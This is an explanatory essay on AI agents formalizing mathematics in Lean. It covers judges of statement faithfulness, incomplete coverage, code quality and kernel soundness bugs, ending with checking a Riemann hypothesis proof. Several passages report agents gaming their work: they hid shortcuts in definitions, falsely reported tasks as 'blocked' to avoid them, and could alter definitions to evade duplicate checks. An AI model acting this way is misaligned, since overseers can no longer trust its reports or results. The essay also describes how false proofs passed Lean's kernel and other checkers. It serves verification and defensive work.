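A model judge is the kind of fallible reviewer that the proof checker was meant to replace. As in Iyengar's experiments, adding a second judge may not help much, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Across all of Zhang and colleagues' systems, Gemini passed 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 passed.

Because Lean checks the proofs, the judge has to get only the final statement and its definitions right, not thousands of lemmas. A wrong lemma statement may waste work, but it cannot make Lean accept a false final theorem. People can also reread a short statement as often as they like.

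This reply is convincing for a single theorem with a short statement, but less so when there are many definitions. If 4.3% of approvals are wrong, as in Zhang and colleagues' samples, and 26 definitions each need approval, the chance that all 26 are right is about 32%. In a library such as ATLAS, where each result is supposed to be useful on its own, about 120 of the 2,855 approved results would be wrong at that rate. The real number could be quite different, since ATLAS used different judges and a different pass mark.

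Human reviewers also make mistakes. In the review of Aristotle's translations, pairs of human reviewers agreed in 76% to 91% of cases, and one reviewer gave the faulty matrix statement full marks. When models later reviewed some of the same work with access to Lean, they found two errors that most human reviewers had missed. One was a translation that omitted the condition that a is at most b, which made the statement false.

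For a team of agents, the timing of the judge's review also matters. If the judge's grade can change partway through, agents no longer know what they are supposed to prove. Turing Agent therefore has the main theorem reviewed before any proof begins and then keeps it fixed. All the agents can then rely on Lean's check of the same statement, even if the judge would have graded it differently on another day. Intermediate statements are reviewed only when an agent is unsure what they mean, because reviewing all of them would take too many resources.

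### Asking the author

Sometimes no reviewer can decide whether a statement is faithful, because the original sentence has two readings. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) presents a system that consults the author. It first goes through the paper in ordinary language. If the context makes the meaning clear, the system records that reading and shows it to the author, who can change it. Otherwise, it stops and asks the author which reading is right.

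The developers tried the system on three of their own papers. For one, which estimates the effect of a treatment under extreme conditions, it listed 94 readings that the text had left implicit, including that a certain inequality holds for both treatments. It also raised four points that only the authors could settle, such as whether a constant may depend on the sample size. A judge that compares the Lean code with the paper could not have answered that question, because the answer isn't in the paper.

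The system also found that five of this paper's seven results were false as printed. For one formula, it constructed an example that met all the paper's assumptions but had a true effect of 3/4, where the formula gives 3/2. The proof used a condition the paper never stated. A false result cannot be proved when it is translated faithfully, so someone has to change the claim, usually by choosing among several possible changes. The authors accepted a weaker version with the missing conditions added, and Lean then accepted all seven revised results. In the second paper, 15 of 29 results needed revision, while all 12 results in the third were correct as printed.

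These examples suggest that the system is good at finding gaps, but they do not measure how often it chooses the wrong reading without asking. An author who gets a list of 94 readings may also approve some without much thought. If the author of an old paper is unavailable, other experts have to decide, as the mathematicians did in the Poincaré project. The system can run without an author and follow its own recommendations, but the developers suggest this only for a first pass.

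## Expert reviews of what acceptance leaves out

A formal statement can be faithful and still cover less than people wanted. Suppose a paper announces a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the Lean code that comes with it proves this:

```lean
∀ a b c : ℕ, 0 < a → 0 < b → 0 < c → a ^ 3 + b ^ 3 ≠ c ^ 3
```

This correctly states the case n = 3, and the proof could pass every check described so far. But it doesn't cover the other exponents, so it would be a mistake to treat the code as a check on the whole paper.

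### Code that proves part of a paper

OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in October 2026, all written by an unreleased model. By Buzzard's count on Xena, 290 of the results came with Lean code, and in about 38 of those (13%) the code did not include a statement of the paper's main theorem.

One of the 38 is a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960. The multiplicity of a local ring is a whole number that measures how badly behaved a geometric space is at one point. For example, it is 1 at a smooth point of a curve and 2 where the curve crosses itself. Lech conjectured that the multiplicity can't go down when one local ring is extended to another in a well-behaved ("flat") way. The paper gives a proof with no restriction on dimension or characteristic. However, the main theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, not the conjecture, though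 Buzzard considers that an impressive achievement.

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI mentions formalizations of "many of the proofs" and promises to add more. Buzzard got the impression that OpenAI published the collection before some of the formalizations were finished.

Summaries of the results can easily lose this distinction. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the papers on theoretical computer science and related fields, puts a "Lean" badge on each family of papers that has a formalization. Its 40 computer science families contain 73 papers, so the badge doesn't show which paper or theorem was formalized. A paper may also solve only part of the problem it is about. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

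Gaps in coverage matter most when one result depends on another. One of the papers shows that no program can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, and its proof relies on two other new results from the same release. Lean code for a supporting paper helps only if it proves the theorem that the later paper uses. An agent that works from the papers and sees that one of them "has Lean code" could wrongly assume that the code proves the needed theorem. Working within Lean prevents this mistake, because the agent can cite only theorems that the code states.

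Partial coverage is still better than none. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Coverage is also easy to confirm for some major results. The release includes a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that the result's formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function.

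### A theorem reviewed twice

Even code that proves exactly the right theorem may be of little use to anyone else. Ilin and Nugent (2026) studied this in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, using Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a standard result in algebraic geometry. Cohomology assigns to a space and some data on it a numbered series of groups that measure how far local pieces of the data fail to fit together. By the theorem, every group numbered higher than the dimension of the space is zero.

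Ilin and Nugent wrote the formal statement by hand, using only Mathlib's definitions so that Claude Code could not make the theorem trivial by redefining its terms. They gave the agent a textbook proof to follow, and after nine working days it had a complete proof of about 5,000 lines, with no `sorry`. One of the two, a Lean expert, then spent a week reviewing the code as a possible contribution to a library. Claude and Codex worked through the resulting checklist for about two weeks, and the expert reviewed the code again.

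| | First review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| File names and layout | Confusing | Clear |
| Theorem statements | Mostly too narrow to reuse | Every requested change made, but hardly any others |
| Definitions | Dozens, many of them unnecessary | No noticeable improvement |
| Lemmas for working with the definitions | Almost none | Present, but too many and too specific |
| Proofs | Long and hard to maintain | Better in some files than in others |

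The agents did well when the reviewer asked for something specific. Several theorems were stated only for short exact sequences (a basic tool for relating one object to another) that came from one construction, but were true for all of them. The agents had no trouble removing the restriction. In other places they had proved only that y is 0 if x is 0, instead of x = y, because the weaker statement was enough for the next step. They fixed these too, even when it meant rewriting a lot of code. But when the reviewer asked them to look for similar cases themselves, they found almost nothing worth changing.

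Definitions were the weakest part. The agent had written 62, and the reviewer thought only one was done properly. That one extended a Mathlib construction from open sets to closed sets, so the agent probably had a good example to copy. Another definition, of finitely generated subsheaves, covered only abelian groups on a topological space, though the idea is much more general. Anyone who needs it for rings would have to define it again and connect the two versions.

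Some definitions only gave a new name to something that already existed. One said roughly that n is less than the dimension of X, which takes a few characters to write directly. A simpler example shows why this does harm:

```lean
def Below (n d : Nat) : Prop := n < d

example : 3 < 5 := by simp        -- succeeds
example : Below 3 5 := by simp    -- fails
```

The two claims mean the same thing, but `simp` matches claims by how they are written and doesn't unfold `Below` unless instructed to. For the same reason, it can't apply Mathlib's facts about `<` to a claim written with `Below`.

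Ilin and Nugent think the successful requests worked because they had a clear endpoint. An agent can tell whether an old name is gone or a theorem has lost a hypothesis. But whether a definition is good depends on proofs that nobody has written yet. The reviewer asked for lemmas about cohomology so that other files would not have to unfold its definition. The agents added a lemma each time a proof needed one, which produced a file of almost 800 lines. A person would have looked for a few general properties instead.

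This evidence comes from one project and one reviewer, who was also an author and knew which version came second. The agents date from spring 2026, and newer ones may well do better. The contrast between the two kinds of request is still convincing, because the same agents handled both in the same code.

### Definitions that other agents inherit

A poor proof does little harm to the rest of a team, since other agents use only the statement it proves. A poor definition can do more harm because later agents write their own theorems about it. By the time someone finds a better version, thousands of lines may need converting, as with the duplicate N-partitions in the combinatorics textbook.

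Lean doesn't flag a definition for being awkward. A wrong definition usually causes trouble eventually, when a theorem that ought to be true can't be proved. With an awkward definition, every theorem can still be proved with more work, and each agent that does the extra work makes the definition harder to replace.

Duplicate definitions can also cause errors that are hard to trace. The agent in the Grothendieck project wrote a definition equivalent to Mathlib's `sheafSections` and named it `sheafH_filtered_colimit_h1_sectionsFunctor`, after unrelated concepts. Suppose one agent proves that the new version respects addition, and another proves the same of Mathlib's. Lean stores each fact with the object it describes. An agent can replace one name with the other because they are equal, but Lean may not treat the two stored facts as the same, and the proof then fails for a reason unrelated to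 the mathematics.

Agents may tolerate clutter better than people. Ilin and Nugent think code like this could be useful in a large collection that agents search for facts, but not in Mathlib, where people need a smaller, more carefully chosen set of theorems. The August proof of Fermat's Last Theorem partly supports this, because its agents succeeded despite much copying. But they had a single goal, and nobody else had to build on their definitions.

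### The dispute over speed

How much these omissions matter depends on what people want the code for. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and five colleagues (2026) want nearly all of mathematics formalized and expect AI to do much of the work, but they are "deeply concerned" by calls to do it as fast as possible. Several of them, including Commelin and Topaz, worked on the Liquid Tensor Experiment.

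Avigad and colleagues mainly argue that a formal proof has little value if nobody uses it. In February 2026, Math, Inc. used AI to formalize results on sphere packing that a human team was already working on. The team later tried to clean up the company's code for the eight-dimensional case, decided it wasn't worth the effort, and discarded the code. The team is now redoing the work properly, still with plenty of help from AI. Avigad and colleagues expect the August proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to have little lasting value either. Mathematicians already believed both theorems, so the only possible benefit was code that helps people generalize results, connect different fields or find better concepts.

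*(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026) gives an example of that kind of gain. A project led by Terence Tao had formalized a theorem whose bound contained the exponent 12. When someone found that changing one constant from 1/9 to 1/8 lowered the exponent to 11, the formal proof was apparently quite easy to update, because Lean shows exactly which steps a change breaks.

Avigad and colleagues also fear that a rushed effort could discourage good research and disrupt the habits it depends on, and they think a large failure might be hard or impossible to recover from. They conclude that "a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all."

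Other mathematicians mainly want to know whether their own results are right. Armstrong's *Autoformalization is now very easy* (2026) lists several papers on fluid flow and related equations that took one to two days each to formalize. One 145-page paper became 270,000 lines of Lean in about 36 hours. A lead agent builds a dependency graph and assigns work to up to 12 others. It also has the main theorems and key lemmas written in Lean and "frozen" so that no agent can change them later. Cheap models write most of the code and get about 80% of it right, and stronger models repair the rest. This is practical because Lean's checks keep the cheap models' mistakes out of finished proofs.

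*A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, says that the quality of autoformalized code matters less because its only purpose is to verify one theorem. The mathematician's job is to read the formal statement, which is much easier to learn than writing proofs. Taylor needed only about ten hours of classes to learn to read such statements.

Taylor also explains why fast verification is valuable. A long paper on differential equations typically has five or six largely separate parts, and a mistake in one can ruin the whole project. If Lean has already checked the early parts, the authors can take bigger risks with the later ones, but that benefit disappears if verification takes a year. For results that nobody fully understands, a quick check may be the main reason to believe them. Avigad and colleagues themselves say the Lean proof removed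 most doubt about OpenAI's solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, although the written proof is mostly incomprehensible.

The two groups disagree less than this suggests. The guide has separate advice for people who want to build a reusable library, and Muñoz-Lahoz maintains one for Banach lattices, the guide authors' field. Taylor thinks careful, human-led formalization gives perhaps the deepest understanding of a theorem. Verifying a single paper does no obvious harm to anyone else's library.

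The main disagreement is with people who want a complete library quickly. In *Formalize everything, now!*, Asher (2026) argues that machines will soon produce more mathematics than people can read, and that machines can build only on what is already formal. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture shows how much background a short argument can need. A formal version that assumed two known results from number theory took about 33,000 lines, and one without those assumptions took 1.2 million. Asher would rather formalize such background once than repeat the work for every new theorem.

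That is a good argument for a shared library, but not for building it hastily. Asher points out that the Fermat, unit distance and sphere packing projects each built their own background in incompatible forms. The proposal therefore calls for a single library with one definition for each concept. Avigad and colleagues want much the same thing. Alonso (2026) reports in *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* that their ten principles include avoiding duplication and reviewing additions publicly, and that they think most of mathematics could be formalized within three years.

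Whether haste does lasting damage depends on whether people are willing to replace bad code. So far they have been. The sphere packing team started again, and Buzzard is continuing with Fermat's Last Theorem, but both projects began before the AI versions appeared. It may be harder to find people or money to formalize a theorem that already has a formal proof, and harder still to replace definitions that other libraries depend on. The fear of lasting damage is reasonable, but nobody has evidence on this yet.

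### Yes-or-no checks for quality

One way to address quality is to give agents more checks like Lean's, and this works well for coverage. A project can list the theorems it requires and count as finished only when all of them have proofs. leanprover's *Lean Eval* (2026), the benchmark behind Lean's public leaderboard, works this way. If the list for the Lech paper had contained the full conjecture, the code for Corollary 5.4 would have failed. But the list has to come from the paper, not from whatever the agents have managed to prove. OpenAI's code for the corollary is in a folder of challenges for Comparator, which checks whether a proof matches an approved statement. The corollary can pass this check because the approved statement is the corollary itself.

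Agents can also infer from a list of required theorems what they can leave out. The agent in the Grothendieck project had one required theorem and proved exactly what that theorem needed. With a longer list, it would have proved more theorems but not necessarily written better definitions.

Duplicates are harder to check for. A program can easily find identical text, and Lean can tell whether a definition is only a new name for something else:

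```lean
example (n d : Nat) : Below n d = (n < d) := rfl    -- accepted
```

This would catch the simplest cases in Ilin and Nugent's review. It would miss the N-partitions, a much more wasteful kind of duplicate, because Lean treats those definitions as different types. It would also flag some useful abbreviations. An agent optimizing only to pass the check could change a definition slightly until Lean no longer detects the match, and the altered copy would leave the project worse off than an exact one.

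Simple rules can also reward the wrong thing. A rule requiring proofs to cite the same earlier results as the textbook would penalize agents for using a Mathlib theorem instead, which they did in most of the cases that Meek and colleagues inspected.

Ilin and Nugent tried having agents shorten the code while making sure it still compiled. This removed some real redundancy, but an agent could shorten code without improving its definitions. A limit on computing effort worked better. Lean stops work on a proof after a set amount of computation, and the agent kept raising the limit, at one point to 64 times the usual value. One of the researchers then told it to make everything compile within the normal limit. The number of unfinished proofs rose from 3 to 24 before the agent recovered, partly by splitting long proofs into named lemmas. The limit helped because splitting proofs this way is good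 practice and was also one of the easiest ways to meet the limit.

During long runs, agents also began trying to avoid the work altogether by reporting that tasks were "blocked" or that Mathlib lacked something essential, much like the "LLM bureaucrats" in the textbook project. Ilin and Nugent had to forbid both excuses in the prompt.

A more direct test of a definition would be to have a new agent use it. The project could set aside some theorems that need the definition, hide them from the agents that write it, and measure how much work the new agent needs to prove them. This would come closer to what Ilin and Nugent mean by a good definition, though it would test only the uses someone had thought of. They did not try this, and recommend having an expert review the definitions, statements and overall organization once the proof is complete, and leaving agents the changes that have a clear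 endpoint.

Finding enough experts is difficult. At the pace of the first Grothendieck review, one person would need 50 years to read the August proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Reviewers can skip most proofs, but a library covering all of mathematics would still have far too many definitions for the available experts to review. *Proof-Refactor* (2026), which describes a system that reorganizes AI-written proofs, recommends treating the lemmas the system generates as drafts until they are ready for a shared library. A team of agents could treat definitions the same way. An agent could use its own draft definition as soon as Lean accepted it, but the rest of the team could not import it until an expert had reviewed it. Experts would then have to read only the definitions that other agents needed.

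## When the checker itself was wrong

All of these reviews assume that a proof Lean accepts is at least valid. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, the independent checker that Anthropic used on its Fermat proof.

### A disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The conjecture concerns a procedure that takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1, then repeats with the result. Starting from 3, this gives 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Collatz conjectured that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and extensive searches had found no exception.

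Kumar's file contained no `sorry`. Brossard (2026) reports in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, a security advisory, that the disproof also depended on no axioms, so `#print axioms` gave no hint of trouble. The sequence below combines the dates in de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) with those in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026):

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
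| About 21 July | nanoda gets a fix for a bug that Jeremy Chen had reported |
| 25 July | Kumar publishes the disproof, which passes Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda |
| 28 July | Kiran Gopinathan reduces it to a short proof of a contradiction and reports the kernel bug |
| One hour later | Lean's developers push a fix, which goes into a release with the same date |

The two checkers had unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel skipped a check on one part of a certain kind of definition. The old version of nanoda checked that part but missed one kind of error. The disproof passed both checkers because it contained that kind of error in the part the kernel didn't check. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

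De Moura stresses that this was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. An agent was very unlikely to trigger it by accident, because Lean normally translates source code before the kernel sees it, and the translation catches this error. An exploit needs code that passes a definition to the kernel directly. De Moura considers proposals to ban such code misguided, because an attacker could tamper with the compiled files instead, and the kernel has to reject bad definitions wherever they come from.

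### The August bug hunt

Patrick Hulin had found another kernel bug a week before Kumar's, with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used a cybersecurity AI to examine the kernel and found several more programming mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), released on 10 August, lists five confirmed soundness bugs, which let Lean accept invalid proofs. Two of them, including the one behind the Collatz disproof, could also get past Comparator when it didn't use an outside checker.

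OpenAI's internal models then found three further ways to prove a contradiction. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes the fixes and reports how other checkers fared:

| Where the fault was | Effect on nanoda |
|---|---|
| Stored results of earlier comparisons in the kernel | Rejected both false proofs that an OpenAI agent built |
| A missing check in the kernel | Accepted the false proof |
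| The runtime, which manages memory for programs written in Lean | None, because nanoda is written in Rust |

All three required deliberately constructed input. They were dangerous to anyone who checks proofs from strangers, but much less so to a team whose agents write ordinary Lean.

### A check mark beside a false proof

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a different kind of failure. The security company was trying out GPT-5.6 for code review when it found a way to make Lean's editor show blue check marks beside a tiny, nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The cause was deeper than a display fault.

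Lean can run a long calculation as compiled code and accept the answer without checking the steps. The compiled version of one function, which cuts pieces out of text, gave a different answer from the function's logical definition on an extreme input, so combining the two answers produces a contradiction.

The kernel worked correctly. It treats an answer from compiled code as an axiom, and `#print axioms` listed a fourth axiom after the standard three. The check marks still appeared because they don't depend on which axioms a proof uses. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement five days later.

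A team can keep out this class of false proofs by allowing only the standard axioms, as the Fermat project did. Long calculations then have to go through the kernel, which is slower than Lean's compiler. But outside checkers have no access to the compiler, so they can't check calculations that rely on it anyway.

### How a contradiction spreads

A proof of a contradiction is much worse for a team than a false lemma in its plan. Suppose Lean has accepted both a statement P and its negation, and let Q be any statement at all:

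```
1.  P           accepted
2.  P or Q      follows from 1
3.  not P       accepted
4.  Q           follows from 2 and 3
```

A false lemma normally stays unproved, so it can waste work but can't end up beneath a theorem that is marked as proved. If the checker accepted a contradiction, that protection would be gone, because any agent that found the contradiction could use it to prove any statement in one line. The dependency graph would mark that statement as proved, along with any theorems above it that had no other unproved dependencies. An agent could also "disprove" a true lemma, and the others would abandon it.

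Fitting the pieces together wouldn't expose the problem either. The wrong Bender–Knuth map in the combinatorics textbook was found because later theorems depended on a property it didn't have, but any later theorem can be proved from a contradiction.

Even a very rare false acceptance matters for hard problems. Suppose one attempt in a million exploits a bug. If agents find a valid proof of a lemma once in 100 attempts, about one accepted proof in 10,000 is invalid. If they find a valid proof once in a million attempts, about half are invalid, and if the lemma itself is false, all of them are. People will look closely at a disproof of a famous conjecture, and Gopinathan found the fault in this one in three days, but nobody would look as closely at one false lemma among the 29,500 in the Fermat proof.

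Recovering from a kernel bug is fairly easy. Brossard advises organizations that use Lean for security-critical work to recheck their existing proofs with a patched kernel. Valid proofs should pass unchanged, so only those that fail, and whatever depends on them, need more work. Recovery is harder with human review, because a journal that discovered a careless referee would have to find new referees for every paper that person had approved.

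### Whether a second checker helps

Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of Isabelle, thinks Lean's developers have put too much faith in independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knows of no case where one caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Isabelle and related systems don't need to store complete proofs for others to check, because only the kernel can create a theorem. Lean does store them, which takes a lot of memory. Paulson compares this to towing a spare car in case of a breakdown and then finding that the spare doesn't work either.

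De Moura draws the opposite conclusion from the same incident. The disproof needed a bug in each of two programs, and one of those bugs already had a fix. On the day Kumar published the disproof, the latest version of nanoda would have rejected it.

The bug hunt strengthened de Moura's case, because nanoda rejected several false proofs that the kernel had accepted. Paulson's claim may still be strictly true, since the people who built those proofs already knew they were false and nanoda only confirmed the errors. But the lack of earlier cases isn't strong evidence against independent checkers, because they can catch a bug only when somebody submits a proof that exploits it. Hardly anyone had reason to write such a proof before 2026.

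A second checker helps more against accidental errors than against deliberate deception. If two programs each had a one in 1,000 chance of missing an accidental error, and their bugs were unrelated, both would miss it only one time in a million. But someone trying to get a false proof past both can look for a bug in each, which is in effect what happened in July. Checkers can also share bugs. lean4lean, another checker for Lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had ported that part of the code.

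Paulson's other argument concerns the size of the kernel. Isabelle's developers build recursive functions and similar tools from a few basic principles, outside the kernel, where a mistake can't lead to a contradiction. Lean and Rocq build much more into the kernel. The Collatz bug was in one of these built-in features, and so were some of the bugs that Selsam found, so the evidence from the summer supports his argument. Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to people who care most about soundness, or Candle, a version of HOL Light that has itself been proved correct. But agents that switched to one of these systems would lose Mathlib, which almost every project described here relies on. Lean's developers are instead simplifying the kernel's logic and adding checkers that come with correctness proofs.

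### Agents that exploit bugs unasked

De Moura commented on the report of the Collatz bug that "this is going to keep happening" because AIs are so good at exploiting kernel bugs. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean with de Moura, qualifies this in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), published on 3 December. He writes that he has not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody explicitly asked it to. The apparent exceptions were publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky.

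The two remarks are compatible, since one is about what agents can do and the other is about what they choose to do. Breitner is well placed to hear of such cases, but can only report exploits that somebody noticed. A false lemma deep in a large project might have gone unnoticed, although a later check with a patched kernel should reveal it.

Agents do cheat in other ways. On Meta's textbooks, they hid shortcuts in definitions, and hid them more subtly when the reviewers became stricter. In December 2025, Jason Rute described in the Zulip Chat Archive a simple trick of placing inconsistent assumptions just before a theorem, where a reader may overlook them. Rute had rarely seen AI exploit Lean's quirks by then. Tricks like these take much less skill than finding a kernel bug, so agents may not have needed one. That could change if people block the easier tricks and keep giving agents lemmas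 they can't prove.

### What each safeguard rules out

Lean's manual recommends stricter checks for proofs from less trustworthy sources. The table includes these and adds a clean rebuild, which means compiling the whole project again from its source code:

| Safeguard | What it rules out | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Clean rebuild | Code that doesn't compile, and compiled files that don't match the source | Anything the kernel wrongly accepts |
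| List of axioms | Missing proofs, invented axioms and answers from compiled code | The Collatz disproof, which used no axioms |
| Second pass through the same kernel | Theorems that somebody added without sending them to the kernel | Bugs in that kernel |
| Several kernels | A bug that only some of them have | A separate bug for each kernel, or one they all share |
| Sandbox and exported proof | Code that interferes with the check | A flaw in the sandbox or the export |
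| Verified checker | Programming mistakes in the checker | Bugs in the compiler, the runtime or the hardware |

The sandbox is necessary because building a Lean project can run any code its author put in it. A malicious project could take over the computer and make any later check on it unreliable. The solution is to build the project inside the sandbox and write the result to a file that contains definitions, statements and proof terms but nothing that can run. Checkers outside the sandbox can read this file safely.

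Lean's developers have made rechecking proofs much easier. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), version 4.35.0 introduced the command `lake check`, which exports a project and checks it again with the official kernel inside a sandbox. An optional "paranoid" mode adds four other kernels: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted, whereas the ordinary version might return a wrong answer.

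If the kernels disagree about a theorem, the team has reason to set it aside before other agents build on it, even if nobody knows yet which kernel is wrong.

### A checker proved consistent

con-leche is the first checker for Lean that is both written in Lean and proved consistent. Its proof uses a translation into set theory. Each Lean statement becomes a set, and each proof of the statement becomes an element of that set. A contradiction, which Lean calls `False`, becomes the empty set. In outline, with square brackets for the translation:

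```
if con-leche accepts e as a proof of P, then [e] is an element of [P]
[False] is the empty set, so it has no elements
therefore con-leche never accepts a proof of False
```

This covers proofs that nobody has written yet, including ones that an AI designs to deceive the checker. It also rules out a contradiction in Lean's logic, provided that set theory has none. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Mathematicians have long known that the two foundations are closely related. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates a relative of Lean's logic into ordinary set theory with some additional very large infinite sets.

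Breitner's first design, which he explained to Claude on 30 July, was more cautious. It would have justified every step of every check in set theory. After a few weeks it could handle a sizable part of Mathlib, but the bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use. con-leche avoids that bookkeeping because its proof covers the checking algorithm once and for all. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. With eight threads (tasks running in parallel), con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, and it executes fewer instructions than the official kernel.

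The argument is slightly circular, since Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and a kernel bug could in principle have let a mistake through. This seems unlikely to have happened by accident, because the known bugs required such unusual input.

A more practical gap is that the proof covers con-leche's code but not the compiler and runtime that turn it into a working program. One of the August bugs was in that runtime. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into a Rust program, con-ron, and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows the same algorithm. A false proof would now have to exploit both Lean's compiler or runtime and Rust's in the same way, which de Moura considers very unlikely.

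Even with all these checks, people still have to read the statement and trust that set theory is consistent and that the hardware, the sandbox, and the tools for exporting and comparing proofs work correctly.

### The Riemann hypothesis in November 2026

These safeguards were soon tested on a very large proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which says where the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie. Alpöge had produced the proof with Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there was no paper for people to read because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians had to rely on the checkers to find out whether the proof was right.

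Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files without an error the same day. The five main theorems used only the three standard axioms, and Lean's kernel accepted every file on a second pass. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded these further results by 22:05 UTC:

| Checker | Verdict | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| nanoda | Accepted | 28 minutes on 80 threads |
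| con-leche, newest version | Accepted | 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| con-leche and con-ron, as supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | Declined | Not reported |
| lean4lean | Accepted, after a higher step limit for five files | Not reported |
| Lean's kernel, on the exported proof | Still running | Not yet known |

A checker can decline a proof as well as accept or reject it. The older versions of con-leche and con-ron did not support one type of definition in the proof, so they returned "declined", which does not indicate whether the proof is valid. The five files that at first exceeded lean4lean's step limit were also valid. A team that treated every result other than acceptance as a rejection would have discarded a correct proof, so agents need to distinguish these results.

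On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. con-ron and several checkers by outside developers had also checked the proof. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that this was the statement Alpöge had proved. These checks correspond to four questions Buzzard had published on 12 November. The last is whether a proof relies on a bug in Lean's kernel.

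The whole process took about a day, though nobody could have read the proof in a year. con-leche did much to settle Buzzard's last question. Without it, a skeptic could have argued that an AI able to write 17 million lines of proof could also find a bug that several kernels shared.

### The cost of a verdict

Anyone can in principle rerun Lean's check, but few people have a computer that can handle the largest projects. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the August proof of Fermat's Last Theorem before announcing it. In Xena, Buzzard recalls putting the code in a sandbox, because AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files. When he tried to compile it, he ran out of memory very quickly. He told Anthropic he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory, and the proof compiled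 there.

With an exported proof, one person can build the project and others can check the result without repeating the build. For the Riemann hypothesis, con-leche needs less than four minutes and about 50 GB of memory, which is more than most laptops have. The exported file also takes up nearly 62 GB of disk space. People who use someone else's export need to know that it came from the published code, so it was very helpful that dozens of builds produced the same file.

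Projects are growing quickly. De Moura mentions one repository with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. If export size and memory use grew in proportion to the number of lines, a billion-line library's export would be about 3.6 terabytes, and con-leche would need about 3 terabytes of memory to check it. De Moura writes that the current method for outside checkers does not scale that far.

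The problem is more pressing for a team at work than for a finished proof, because the team's project keeps changing. If a full check takes hours, agents have to build on results that only the official kernel has accepted, and a false result could spread through the project before another checker tests it. Lean's developers are working on a more compact export format and on incremental checking, so that an outside checker would have to examine only what has changed.
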